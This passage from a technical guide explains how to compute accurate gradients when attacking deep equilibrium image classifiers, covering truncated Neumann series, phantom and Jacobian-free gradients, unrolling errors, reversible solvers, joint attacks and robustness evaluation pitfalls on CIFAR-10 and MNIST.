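| Unrolled phantom | Same as Neumann at a fixed point | k layer applications, forward and back | Grows with k | Leaves out the later terms of the series |
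| Jacobian-free | I | One product | Constant | Ignores J altogether |
| SHINE | −Bₙᵀ | Slightly more than Jacobian-free | The forward solver's stored updates | Knows J only where the solver moved |

Approximate gradients make the backward pass much faster. For a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, Ramzi and colleagues timed the full backward solve at 210 milliseconds, SHINE at 16 and the Jacobian-free gradient at 13. The forward solve took about 250 milliseconds whichever method was used.

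But approximate gradients save a tester little time. Training repeats the backward pass for every batch in every epoch, while PGD-10 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 32, needs only about 3,130 backward passes, which take 11 minutes at 210 milliseconds each. Researchers designed these approximations to reduce the computation needed for training, and there is rarely a good reason to use them for the same purpose in an evaluation.

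### How much a truncated series leaves out

The error of the undamped series has a simple form. Subtracting the first k terms from the whole series leaves

(Jᵀ)ᵏ + (Jᵀ)ᵏ⁺¹ + … = (Jᵀ)ᵏ (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹.

Suppose the layer is a contraction with factor ρ, so that multiplying by J or Jᵀ never lengthens a vector by more than ρ < 1. The norm of the inverse is then at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ), and the error in D is at most

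ρᵏ / (1 − ρ).

A more useful bound applies to the vector u = (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ ∂L/∂z, which the backward pass is meant to compute. The series truncated after k terms differs from u by exactly (Jᵀ)ᵏu, so its relative error is at most ρᵏ. With five terms, this bound is below 4% for ρ = 0.5, but it rises to 59% for ρ = 0.9 and to a nearly useless 95% for ρ = 0.99.

Damping weakens the guarantee further. The same derivation holds with 1 − λ(1 − ρ) in place of ρ, so for ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 the factor becomes 0.95, and five terms guarantee only that the error is at most 77%. Guaranteeing an error below 1% takes 44 undamped terms or 90 damped ones. Geng and colleagues used k = 5 and λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where they wanted a stable direction for training and did not need an error that small.

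All of this assumes that the layer is a contraction, and the evidence on whether trained layers are contractions is mixed. Wu Fung and colleagues found that theirs contracted on batches of training data without any constraint. Geng and colleagues measured spectral radii on ImageNet that usually exceeded 1, although the damped layer's stayed close to 1. Ramzi and colleagues estimated a nonlinear version of the spectral radius for three trained multiscale DEQs and got values between 194 and 234. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the architectures and measurements differ, but a tester cannot assume that ρ < 1.

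Without a contraction, extra terms can make the gradient worse. For the toy layer f(z; x) = az + x, the exact inverse is 1/(1 − a). With a = −1.1, the series 1 − 1.1 + 1.21 − … diverges. With damping of λ = 0.5, C is −0.05 and the sum converges to the correct value, 1/2.1.

When a = 1.5, the true inverse is −2, but every term of the series is positive for every choice of λ. Every phantom gradient therefore has the wrong sign, as does the Jacobian-free gradient. With Broyden's method, this layer still passes the convergence check and has a correct implicit gradient, but an attacker using any of the series gradients would move in the wrong direction.

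### A worked example with two state components

Truncation can also mislead an attacker when the layer is a perfectly good contraction. Let

Jᵀ = [[0.5, −0.6], [0, 0.5]], ∂f/∂x = I, ∂L/∂z = (1, 1).

The norm of this matrix is about 0.88. The inverse of I − Jᵀ is [[2, −2.4], [0, 2]], so the true gradient is (−0.4, 2). The Jacobian-free gradient is (1, 1), which has the wrong sign in its first component.

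PGD under an l-infinity limit uses only the signs. A step of size ε along sign(ĝ), where ĝ is the attacker's estimate, changes the loss to first order by ε times the sum of gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ), where g is the true gradient. With the right signs the gain is 0.4ε + 2ε = 2.4ε. With the first sign wrong it is −0.4ε + 2ε = 1.6ε, a third less. Adding terms of the series gives:

| Terms k | Gradient estimate | Cosine similarity to true gradient | Backward relative residual | Gain from a sign step |
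|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.6ε |
| 2 | (0.9, 1.5) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.6ε |
| 3 | (0.55, 1.75) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.6ε |
| 4 | (0.225, 1.875) | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.6ε |
| 5 | (−0.0125, 1.9375) | 0.98 | 0.11 | 2.4ε |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. It rises steadily from 0.55 to 0.95 while the sign step does not improve. All of the sign step's improvement comes at k = 5, when the first component crosses zero. Damping delays this further. With λ = 0.5, that component does not get the correct sign until the eleventh term, and the estimate at k = 5 is about (0.64, 1.53).

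The cause is the entry −0.6, which feeds the second component of ∂L/∂z into the first component of the gradient with a negative sign. The identity matrix does not mix components, so the Jacobian-free gradient misses this contribution, and each further term of the series adds only part of it. Small components of the true gradient are the most likely to end up with the wrong sign, because a modest error is enough to flip them. One flipped small component has little effect, but an image has 3,072 components, so the effects of many flips can add up.

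The general bound would have been a poor guide here, because it guarantees the correct first sign only from k = 14, when ρᵏ falls below the share of the gradient's length that lies in the first component. Measuring on the actual model is better. If a tester can compute an accurate g for a few dozen images, a natural measure is the fraction of the possible gain that the estimate achieves, which here is 1.6/2.4, or 67%. Otherwise, the tester can still use the backward residual, although the table shows that 0.17 was not small enough.

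### Separating forward error from backward error

So far we have assumed that the state is an exact fixed point. In practice the forward solver returns a state ẑ at some distance from z*, which adds an error that no choice of D can remove. Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, bounded this error and the error from D separately. They were mainly interested in tuning hyperparameters by gradient descent, but their theorems cover any quantity that depends on the fixed point of a contraction.

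Let M bound the size of ∂f/∂x and G the size of ∂L/∂z. Let s bound how fast ∂f/∂x, ∂L/∂z and J change as z changes, and let σ be the relative error of the backward solve. For a loss that depends on x only through the state, their bound then simplifies to

error ≤ s [ (M + G)/(1 − ρ) + MG/(1 − ρ)² ] · ‖ẑ − z*‖ + [ MG/(1 − ρ) ] · σ.

The part with ‖ẑ − z*‖ comes from the forward solve, and the part with σ comes from the backward solve. Plain iteration on the backward equation gives σ ≤ ρᴷ after K iterations. Running the backward solver longer shrinks only the part with σ.

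The bound also gives forward error more weight than backward error, with a factor of 1/(1 − ρ)². When ρ = 0.9, this factor is 100, while the factor on backward error is only 10. A tester with a fixed compute budget should usually use it on the forward solve first, as long as this does not change the classifier under test.

The Jacobian-free gradient behaves differently. Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2023), in *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms*, compared bounds for the derivative dz*/dx, before multiplication by ∂L/∂z. In the notation above:

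- Jacobian-free: ρM/(1 − ρ) + s‖ẑ − z*‖
- implicit: [ sM/(1 − ρ)² + s/(1 − ρ) ] · ‖ẑ − z*‖

The error in the implicit gradient goes to zero as the forward solver converges. The bound on the Jacobian-free gradient's error has a floor of ρM/(1 − ρ) that more forward iterations don't remove, but it is much less sensitive to error in the state. With M = s = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for a state at distance e from the fixed point, the bound is 9 + e for the Jacobian-free gradient and 110e for the implicit gradient. The Jacobian-free bound is therefore smaller when e exceeds about 0.083.

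These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be ordered differently. Still, they make it less surprising that a gradient that takes less compute can produce a stronger attack than the implicit gradient when the model's solver has not converged. Bolte and colleagues also point out that differentiating through the last K iterations instead of one is a compromise. It replaces ρ with ρᴷ in the numerator of the floor, giving ρᴷM/(1 − ρ).

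Grazzi and colleagues tested what happens when the contraction assumption fails. They trained small equilibrium models with 200 state units on 5,000 handwritten digits, allowing 20 forward and 20 backward iterations. When they forced the layer to be a contraction, implicit gradients and backpropagation through the 20 forward steps worked equally well. Without the constraint, training with implicit gradients was stable at only a few learning rates, and backpropagation was less affected. They concluded that backpropagating through the iterations is more reliable when there is no contraction, although in their theory the implicit gradient is better under a contraction.

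### When an approximate gradient still points uphill

An estimate does not have to be accurate to be useful. If its inner product with the true gradient is positive, a small enough step along it raises the loss. Geng and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for this. Their theorem concerns gradients with respect to the weights θ, and when only the inverse changes, it requires

‖D(I − Jᵀ) − I‖ < 1/κ²,

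where κ is the condition number of ∂f/∂θ, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The proof is short. The left-hand side measures how far D is from being a true inverse, and the condition says that this error is too small to reverse the inner product even after ∂f/∂θ has stretched some directions much more than others.

For the undamped Neumann series, D(I − Jᵀ) − I equals −(Jᵀ)ᵏ, so ρᵏ < 1/κ² is enough. For the Jacobian-free gradient this becomes ρ < 1/κ², which is essentially the condition Wu Fung and colleagues need for their proof. Both conditions are strict. With ρ = 0.9 and κ = 10, the series needs 44 terms, while Geng and colleagues use five. Wu Fung and colleagues report that training worked without enforcing their condition.

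The practical case for phantom gradients therefore depends on measurements. Geng and colleagues first used a one-layer network with a contraction factor of 0.9 and solved for the fixed point until the relative error fell below 0.00001. They computed the reference gradient both by backpropagating through all the forward iterations and by solving the backward equation with 20 steps of Broyden's method. The two results had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. This is a good check for testers to copy because the two calculations share little beyond the layer itself. The phantom gradient's cosine similarity to the reference tended to rise with k, and a small λ slowed the rise.

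They then measured the cosine similarity while training a small multiscale DEQ, with 170,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. It stayed clearly positive but declined slightly. This is unhelpful for robustness testing, because the tester attacks the finished model, where the approximation was least accurate.

The theory also does not apply to gradients with respect to the image. The proof requires that (∂f/∂θ)ᵀ send no nonzero state vector to zero. Wu Fung and colleagues justify this by noting that a network usually has far more weights than state components. In an attack, the image takes the place of the weights, and it can have far fewer values than the state. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the model of Ramzi and colleagues has 50,000 state components. The matrix (∂f/∂x)ᵀ must therefore send many nonzero vectors to zero. Its smallest singular value, in the sense the theorem requires, is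 then zero, so no approximate D can satisfy the condition.

If the input to the worked example is instead a single number that feeds only the first state component, with J and ∂L/∂z unchanged, the true gradient is −0.4 and the Jacobian-free gradient is 1. The two have opposite signs, so a small step along the estimate lowers the loss, even though the layer is still a contraction and the state is an exact fixed point.

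### Why training tolerates errors that weaken an attack

Clean accuracy after training hardly reflects the quality of the gradient. Researchers have trained good classifiers with all of these gradients, but this doesn't show that the gradients are good enough to attack with. Ramzi and colleagues provide strong evidence for this. They built a variant of SHINE that makes extra solver updates in the direction the backward pass needs, and it came much closer to the exact inverse than ordinary SHINE or the Jacobian-free gradient did. Yet its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 93.04%, against 93.14% for ordinary SHINE, 93.09% for the Jacobian-free gradient and 93.51% for the full backward solve.

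One reason is that each weight update combines the gradients of many images, and training makes many thousands of updates. Ramzi and colleagues conjecture that this averages out part of the error. An attack, however, works on one image for perhaps ten steps. If J changes little within the small ball that the attacker is allowed to search, the error points in much the same direction at every step and does not cancel out. In the worked example, all ten steps of PGD-10 would push the first component the wrong way.

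Training and attacks also have different goals. Geng and colleagues proved that gradient descent with an error of at most ε in each gradient still approaches a region where the true gradient is small, up to a remainder proportional to ε. That can be enough for training, since many sets of weights classify well. An attacker has to push one image across a decision boundary before reaching the edge of the ball, so a third less gain per step can determine whether the attack succeeds.

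If an estimated gradient has a positive inner product with the true one, a small step along the estimate raises the loss. PGD, however, steps along the signs of the estimate, and that step can lower the loss. Suppose the true gradient is (−2, 1.5) and the estimate is (0.1, 1). Their inner product is 1.3, so following the estimate raises the loss. The sign step is (ε, ε), which changes the loss by −2ε + 1.5ε = −0.5ε. The first component of the estimate has the wrong sign, but it is small enough to have little effect on a step along the estimate. The sign function gives it the same size as the second component, and the loss falls because the true gradient is larger in the first component.

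Finally, a gradient too inaccurate for its purpose is easier to miss in an attack than in training, because it inflates the measured robust accuracy instead of producing a noticeably poor classifier.

### The curse of unrolling

Backpropagating through the whole forward iteration, starting from the zero state, seems to avoid the inverse. The resulting derivative converges to that of the fixed point if the layer is a contraction, but its error can grow before it shrinks. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *The Curse of Unrolling*.

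A layer with one state component is enough to produce it. Let f(z; x) = xz + 1, so that the input controls how strongly the state feeds back on itself. The fixed point is 1/(1 − x) and its derivative is 1/(1 − x)². At x = −0.9 the derivative is 0.277. Plain iteration brings the state closer to the fixed point at every step, by a factor of 0.9. The error in the derivative after t steps, however, has size

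0.277 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ × (1 + 1.9(t − 1)).

One factor shrinks exponentially and the other grows linearly, and at first the growth outweighs the decay. The error rises from 0.277 after one step to 1.94 after ten, seven times the derivative itself, and then starts to fall. It also alternates in sign, so for many odd values of t the unrolled derivative is negative although the fixed point's derivative is positive. Neither the error's initial growth nor its alternating sign is visible in the forward residual.

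The growing factor appears because the early states are far from the fixed point and depend on x. Each step adds an error from using an inaccurate state, and later steps carry that error forward. Scieur and colleagues proved that the same product of growth and decay applies to gradient descent on quadratic functions, under a further assumption about how the function depends on its parameters. With the step size that minimises fastest in the worst case, the error in the derivative can grow for a number of steps proportional to the condition number of the problem, and by a factor of the same order. Smaller steps avoid this growth but eventually converge more slowly. The bound that Grazzi and colleagues proved for general contractions contains a similar term, t · ρᵗ⁻¹.

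Leaving the early iterations out of the derivative can reduce the error. When the toy layer runs for 40 steps, backpropagating through all of them gives an error of 0.34, while backpropagating through only the last 20 gives 0.14. Dropping too many steps raises the error again, to 0.26 when only the last step is used. If the starting state is the fixed point itself, held constant, the error after K further steps is 0.277 × 0.9ᴷ, which shrinks with each step. The unrolled phantom gradient uses this arrangement, starting from the solver's final state. It therefore largely avoids the curse when the forward solver has converged, but the truncation error remains.

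The curse concerns error measured against the derivative of the fixed point. If the deployed model itself predicts after ten plain iterations, the attacker needs the full derivative through those ten iterations, even if it is far from the derivative of the fixed point. The curse matters to a tester when the attack iterates differently from the model, for example when the attacker unrolls plain iteration from zero but the model uses Broyden's method.

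### Exact gradients from a reversible solver

The obstacle to backpropagating through the model's real forward pass has been memory. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* removes it with a solver that can run backwards. The solver keeps two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)yₙ + βf(zₙ; x)

zₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)zₙ + βf(yₙ₊₁; x)

The parameter β controls the damping. Because the second line uses the new y, anyone who has the pair at step n + 1 can recover the pair at step n with simple algebra:

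zₙ = (zₙ₊₁ − βf(yₙ₊₁; x)) / (1 − β)

yₙ = (yₙ₊₁ − βf(zₙ; x)) / (1 − β)

The backward pass reconstructs each earlier pair just before using it. Its running time is proportional to the number of forward steps, but its memory use does not grow with them. The method computes the gradient through the steps that the model took, including the intermediate states. It does not approximate an inverse, so the formula with D no longer applies.

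The reversible solver's gradient is exact only up to rounding error, and each reverse step magnifies that error by dividing by 1 − β. At β = 0.9 the error grows about tenfold per step, or a hundred million times over eight steps, which would be too much for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At β = 0.5 it grows by a factor of about 256 over eight steps. But a smaller β slows the forward solver. For a contraction with ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed shrinkage factor per step is 0.91 at β = 0.9 and 0.95 at β = 0.5. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* recommends values between 0.5 and 0.9 and performs the solver's additions and subtractions in 64-bit precision. A tester can verify the gradient on a few images by storing all the forward states and backpropagating in the ordinary way.

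The method gives a model's exact gradient only if the model uses this solver. If a tester attached it to a DEQ that runs eight steps of Broyden's method, it would give the exact gradient of a different computation. If both solvers converge to the same fixed point, the tester can still use the reversible gradient to craft adversarial images and then check them on the original model.

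## Comparing attacks that use different gradients at the final state

A tester cannot know in advance which approximate gradient will attack a DEQ best. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* that earlier robustness evaluations of DEQs used inexact gradients, which raises concerns about gradient obfuscation. The remedy is to attack the same model several times, changing only the gradient each time, and keep the lowest accuracy.

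### Changing only the gradient

The attacks must differ only in the gradient they use, so they need the same checkpoint, forward solver, solver iteration limit, test images, perturbation limit, loss, and number and size of attack steps. PGD often starts from a random point in the ball, so the attacks should also share their starting points. The step count must be high enough for each attack to converge. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which proposes automatic tests for failed attacks, lists too few iterations among the mistakes in past evaluations.

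Code that computes an unrolled gradient may also change the forward pass, because it appends the unrolled steps to the solver's output. The tester should therefore save each attacked image and classify it again with the model exactly as its users run it. An image that fools the model only when the extra steps are present is not an adversarial example for the model under test.

Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest result is the tightest bound. It is better still to combine the attacks image by image and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* likewise recommends comparing attacks on each example instead of by dataset averages.

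The unrolled gradient depends on the number of steps k and the damping factor λ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (2023), a follow-up from Yang and colleagues' group, unrolled each of the solver's eight states for one to nine steps with two damping factors and reported the lowest accuracy across the 144 resulting attacks. Attacks with λ = 0.5 were always stronger than attacks with λ = 1, contrary to what Yang and colleagues had found, so the best setting for one model may not be the best for another.

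### The gap between the implicit and unrolled gradients

In the solver-budget comparison described earlier, Yang and colleagues attacked each DEQ-Large model with both gradients. On the 8/7 unrolling-trained model, PGD-10 left 48.03% accuracy with the implicit gradient and 42.67% with the unrolled one (k = 5, λ = 0.5). On at least 536 of the 10,000 test images, therefore, the attack succeeded with the unrolled gradient but failed with the implicit one. On the 50/50 implicit-trained model, the accuracies were 37.29% and 36.70%, a difference of only 59 images.

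Variation between training runs cannot explain either gap, because the attacks in each comparison were run on the same model. Different random starts might explain the gap of 59 images, but they are very unlikely to explain the gap of 536.

The averages don't show how many images survive both attacks. The unrolling-trained model classified 78.03% of clean images correctly. If all the images that survive either attack are among these, between 12.67% and 42.67% of all images survive both. The share is probably near the top of that range, since the attacks are likely to succeed on many of the same images.

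The choice of gradient also affects comparisons between models. The unrolling-trained model is 10.7 points more robust than the 50/50 model under attacks that use the implicit gradient, but only 6.0 points more robust under attacks that use the unrolled gradient.

The gap does not shrink steadily as the solver budget grows. It was 4.4 points for the 30/30 model, while for the 18/20 model the unrolled gradient gave a very slightly weaker attack. Someone who tested only the 18/20 model would have concluded that the choice of gradient makes no difference.

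When Yang and colleagues raised the backward solver's limit from seven iterations to 20, accuracy fell by only about one point. That leaves most of the 5.4-point gap on the unrolling-trained model unexplained. Twenty iterations might still be too few, since Broyden's method can diverge on the backward equation. A tester can check this by measuring the backward residual.

### Why the unrolled gradient suits this model

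A more likely explanation lies in the forward pass. The unrolling-trained model does not predict from the eighth solver state, z_8. It applies the damped layer five more times and predicts from the result. Write G for those five steps, so that the final state is G(z_8; x). Its full derivative with respect to the image is

∂G/∂x + (∂G/∂z_8)(dz_8/dx).

The unrolled gradient uses the first term, which automatic differentiation computes exactly, and drops the second. It is therefore the true gradient of the last steps the model runs, with z_8 held constant. The implicit gradient is derived for a fixed point, but this model only comes near one, with a relative residual of 0.04.

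The dropped term is not necessarily small. For a layer with contraction factor 0.9 and λ = 0.5, up to 77% of a difference in z_8 can remain after five damped steps, so even 42.67% may overstate the model's robustness to an attacker who uses the full gradient.

Which gradient is better depends on the computation the model performs, as the toy layer with a = 1.5 showed under its two solvers.

The unrolled gradient differentiates five extra steps that the 50/50 model does not run, but the difference hardly matters near a fixed point, and the two attacks perform about equally well. The results for the 30/30 model are harder to explain. Its solver may have failed to converge on some images, but Yang and colleagues did not plot its residuals.

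The 2023 follow-up found no sign that attacked images were harder for the solver than clean ones in an adversarially trained DEQ, where the relative residuals had similar distributions on both. If attacked images were harder, the implicit gradient would become less accurate as the attack proceeded.

Other defences that rely on a numerical solver show the same problem, sometimes with larger gaps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested SODEF, a defence built on a neural ordinary differential equation, which computes its output by integrating a learned equation over time. The usual gradient for such a model comes from solving a second equation, much as in a DEQ, and is exact only in theory. Under AutoAttack, SODEF kept 57.76% accuracy with that gradient and 49.28% with direct backpropagation through the defence. The same classifier without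 SODEF kept 53.69%, so SODEF appeared to add four points of robustness with the usual gradient but in fact reduced robustness.

Lee and Kim also tested DiffPure, which uses a generative model to remove perturbations from an image before classifying it. Backpropagating through the whole process took too much memory, so they differentiated a shortened version with fewer steps. Attacking with this approximate gradient lowered accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. They recommend backpropagating through the full defence if there is enough memory, and otherwise through a shortened version.

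For a DEQ with eight forward iterations, the tester may be able to store all eight states and differentiate through Broyden's updates as well as the layer. This would restore the term that the unrolled gradient drops. The updates divide by quantities that can become very small near convergence, so the tester would need to check this gradient too, for example against finite differences on a few images.

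A tester can also vary how many steps the network runs before the attack takes its gradient, and plot accuracy against that number. Mansingh and colleagues did this for networks trained by equilibrium propagation, a different method whose networks also settle into a steady state. Their PGD attack became more effective as the number of time steps increased to about 70, after which its effectiveness levelled off. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of network steps tried, the attack may not yet be at full strength.

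### Why the training gradient is not enough

In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked images generated with its training gradient. It can reduce its loss on them by becoming robust, or by changing so that this gradient no longer leads to real adversarial examples. A test with the same gradient cannot distinguish the two. The 8/7 implicit-trained model, with its false 80% robust accuracy, is the extreme case.

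Smaller distortions in these comparisons are harder to notice. When each of Yang and colleagues' models is attacked only with the gradient it was trained with, the 30/30 implicit-trained model scores 41.51% and the 8/7 unrolling-trained model scores 42.67%, so they look about equally robust. When both are attacked with the unrolled gradient, the implicit-trained model drops to 37.12% and the difference grows from 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points.

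The test should still include the training gradient, since it can give the strongest available attack. It gave the stronger of the two attacks on the unrolling-trained model. But it should not be the only gradient used, either in the test or when choosing a checkpoint. It is safer to attack every candidate checkpoint with several gradients on held-out images and choose the one whose lowest accuracy across those attacks is highest.

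Papers that report robustness results should therefore state which gradients they used for training and for the attack, including k, λ and the solver limits. "PGD-10" alone does not identify the attack on a DEQ, and readers who don't know the training gradient cannot judge whether the test was independent of the training.

### An attack that updates the state, adjoint and input together

PGD on a DEQ is slow because every step waits for two solvers to finish. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, merged the three loops into one. Their attack keeps a state z, a perturbation δ and the adjoint u, which is the vector that the backward solver normally computes. Each iteration moves all three a little:

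z ← (1 − α_z) z + α_z f(z; x + δ)

u ← (1 − α_u) u + α_u (Jᵀu + ∂L/∂z)

δ ← Π( δ + α_δ (∂f/∂x)ᵀ u )

The first line is a damped forward step and the second a damped backward step. The third moves the image in the direction computed from the current u, and Π keeps δ inside the allowed ball. Gurumurthy and colleagues used step sizes α_z = 0.8 and α_u = 0.6 and applied Anderson acceleration to the whole system.

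If z, u and δ all stop changing, z is a true fixed point for the attacked image, u solves the backward equation exactly, and no small permitted change to δ raises the loss to first order. δ is not necessarily the worst perturbation in the ball, since PGD can also stop at such a point.

On one MNIST image, 80 iterations of the joint attack took 1,401 milliseconds, while 20 iterations of PGD took 4,360. Each joint iteration took about 18 milliseconds and each PGD iteration 218, so the joint attack was about three times as fast overall even with four times as many iterations.

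Gurumurthy and colleagues tested small multiscale DEQs under an l2 limit, which bounds the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel:

| Dataset and l2 limit | Training | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under joint attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | Ordinary | 80.1 ± 1.87 | 65.88 ± 4.72 |
| MNIST, 1 | Adversarial, PGD | 96.53 ± 0.05 | 95.74 ± 0.04 |
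| MNIST, 1 | Adversarial, joint | 95.74 ± 0.22 | 96.63 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | Ordinary | 2.38 ± 0.41 | 3.71 ± 4.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | Adversarial, PGD | 37.40 ± 0.26 | 36.17 ± 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | Adversarial, joint | 37.31 ± 0.67 | 37.77 ± 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Ordinary | 4.54 ± 1.33 | 4.85 ± 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial, PGD | 51.77 ± 0.75 | 50.14 ± 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial, joint | 51.39 ± 0.56 | 51.25 ± 0.66 |

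On the normally trained MNIST models, the joint attack found adversarial examples for at least 14% of images where PGD failed. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks performed similarly. These results do not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the attacks also differ in the number and size of their steps. With more steps, PGD might have matched the joint attack on MNIST.

The adversarially trained rows also suggest that testing a model with the attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. In five of the six rows, accuracy was higher under the training attack. Most of the differences are about a point or less, so the pattern across rows is stronger evidence than any single row.

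Gurumurthy and colleagues report that joint systems often take 50 to 100 iterations to converge, while an ordinary DEQ takes 10 to 20. They warn that stopping the joint attack before it converges during adversarial training would significantly reduce robustness, although stopping early was acceptable in their image-generation experiments.

The same problem would affect a test. If u starts at zero and the state is already at its fixed point, the early values of u are the partial sums of a damped Neumann series. In the earlier worked example with two state components, and with α_u = 0.6 but no acceleration, the first eight nonzero updates would push the first component of δ the wrong way. Ten iterations are too few to undo that, though 80 are enough. A joint attack stopped that early would leave accuracy too high and make the model look more robust than it is.

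Gurumurthy and colleagues keep the iterate with the best objective value for each image. If an attacker does the same, the loss at that iterate may be high only because z has not converged, so the attacker has to confirm each success with the ordinary forward solver.

### A sanity test on an undefended model

Before relying on a gradient to test a defended DEQ, a tester can try it on a DEQ that had no adversarial training. Yang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.00% with the unrolled gradient and to 8.90% with an adjoint estimate built during the forward pass, alongside the solver's iterations.

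That 8.90% reflects a failure of the attack and is not evidence that the model is robust. The attack with the unrolled gradient found an adversarial example for every test image the model had classified correctly, including those the other attack missed. An attack that misses examples this easy to find will probably miss more on a model with some robustness. Subtracting 8.90 points from later results would not correct for this, because the error in the gradient depends on the model.

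*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) develops a more formal test of this kind and concludes that an attack that fails it will most likely overestimate robustness. The test could have exposed weak evaluations for eleven of thirteen peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later broke.

An attack that leaves accuracy above zero has clearly failed only if other evidence shows that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit. On Gurumurthy and colleagues' normally trained MNIST models, neither attack brought accuracy near zero. The joint attack's 65.88% proves that PGD's 80.1% was too high, but the images still classified correctly may have no adversarial example within the limit. Raising the limit helps to settle this, since accuracy should eventually fall to about 10%, the level of random guessing with ten balanced classes.

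Reducing accuracy to zero is only a minimum requirement. At 8/255, an undefended CIFAR-10 model is so easy to fool that an attack may succeed on every image even if many of its gradient signs are wrong. A harder test lowers the perturbation limit until the model still classifies about half the images correctly under the best attack, then compares the gradients at that limit.

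## How to attack the states the solver passes through

A DEQ can predict from one of the solver's earlier states instead of its final one. An attacker then needs to know how the image affects that state, but the implicit function theorem doesn't apply because the state is not a fixed point.

### Early-state and ensemble defences

Every state the solver visits has the same shape as the final state, so the classifier head, which turns a state into class scores, can take any of them as input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary networks such as ResNets, whose intermediate layers often have a different shape from the head's input.

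Yang, Pang and Liu, whose CIFAR-10 models supplied most of the earlier figures, used this property in two defences. The early-state defence predicts from one chosen state z_m. The ensemble defence predicts from the average of all N states,

z̄ = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_N) / N.

Neither requires retraining. To choose the exit step m, they attack the final state with ready-made PGD-10, measure each state's accuracy on the attacked images, and keep the most accurate state. Yang, Li and colleagues adopted the same rule and always used the second-to-last state, z_7 in their eight-iteration solver.

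This rule is weak because PGD optimised those images against the final state, so a high score at z_m may only mean that the perturbations do not transfer to z_m. Picking the best of eight such scores favours the state to which they transfer least.

There is also a real reason why early states might be more robust. Suppose that changing the image by Δx shifts the layer's output by at most M‖Δx‖, and that the layer shrinks existing differences between states by a factor ρ < 1. Under plain iteration from zero, the distance between the clean and attacked states after n steps is then at most

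M‖Δx‖ (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.9 this is 2.7 M‖Δx‖ at the third state and 10 M‖Δx‖ at the fixed point. But the states start from zero, so the differences between classes may be reduced by as much at the third state. On the toy layer f(z; x) = az + x, stopping early shrinks the output and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor, so it doesn't improve robustness. Testing whether it does in a real model requires an attack aimed at the exit state.

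The toy layer with a = 1.5 shows that an attack can fail even when the solver converges and the gradient is exact, if the gradient is for a state the model does not use. Broyden's method goes from 0 to x and then to the fixed point, −2x, so the implicit derivative is −2. A model that exits after the first step outputs x, whose derivative is 1, so PGD with the implicit gradient would move the image the wrong way at every step.

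Intermediate-state attacks therefore matter most when the model predicts from an early state or an average of states. They also matter when the model predicts from a final state that has not converged, because that state is effectively an intermediate one. If the final state has converged, the implicit gradient is already correct, and an intermediate gradient is only another approximation to try.

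Yang, Li and colleagues also trained models with early exits in mind, computing the adversarial training loss at a randomly chosen state instead of always at the last one. The solver could stop once it reached the chosen state, so standard adversarial training ran about a third faster, at 39.9 samples per second instead of 30.2.

### Simultaneous adjoint

The implicit gradient depends on the adjoint, the vector u that satisfies u = Jᵀu + ∂L/∂z. An ordinary backward solver starts computing u only after the forward solver has finished. The simultaneous adjoint, one of two methods that Yang, Pang and Liu developed, updates an estimate u_n alongside each state z_n, so the attacker has a gradient for every state.

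Broyden's method already maintains B_n, an estimate of the inverse of J − I. Starting from z_0 = 0, u_0 = 0 and B_0 = −I, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the forward residual, g_n = f(z_n; x) − z_n.
2. Compute the adjoint residual, h_n = Jᵀu_n + ∂L/∂z − u_n, with J and ∂L/∂z both taken at z_n.
3. Update the adjoint: u_{n+1} = u_n − β B_nᵀ h_n, where β is a step size.
4. Update the state: z_{n+1} = z_n − α B_n g_n.
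5. Update B_n from the changes Δz = z_{n+1} − z_n and Δg = g_{n+1} − g_n:

B_{n+1} = B_n + (Δz − B_n Δg)(Δzᵀ B_n) / (Δzᵀ B_n Δg).

Multiplying the adjoint by (∂f/∂x)ᵀ at z_n gives the gradient with respect to the image.

The same B_n can serve both updates because the forward residual has derivative J − I with respect to z, and the adjoint residual has the transpose, (J − I)ᵀ, as its derivative with respect to u. Transposing an estimate of one inverse therefore gives an estimate of the other.

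SHINE also reuses B_n, but only once, at the end of the forward solve. One step of the simultaneous adjoint from u = 0 with β = 1 gives exactly the SHINE estimate, −B_nᵀ ∂L/∂z. Later steps correct the estimate using products with the true Jᵀ. In directions where B_n has not yet been updated and still acts like −I, a step is approximately u ← Jᵀu + ∂L/∂z, which adds another term of the Neumann series.

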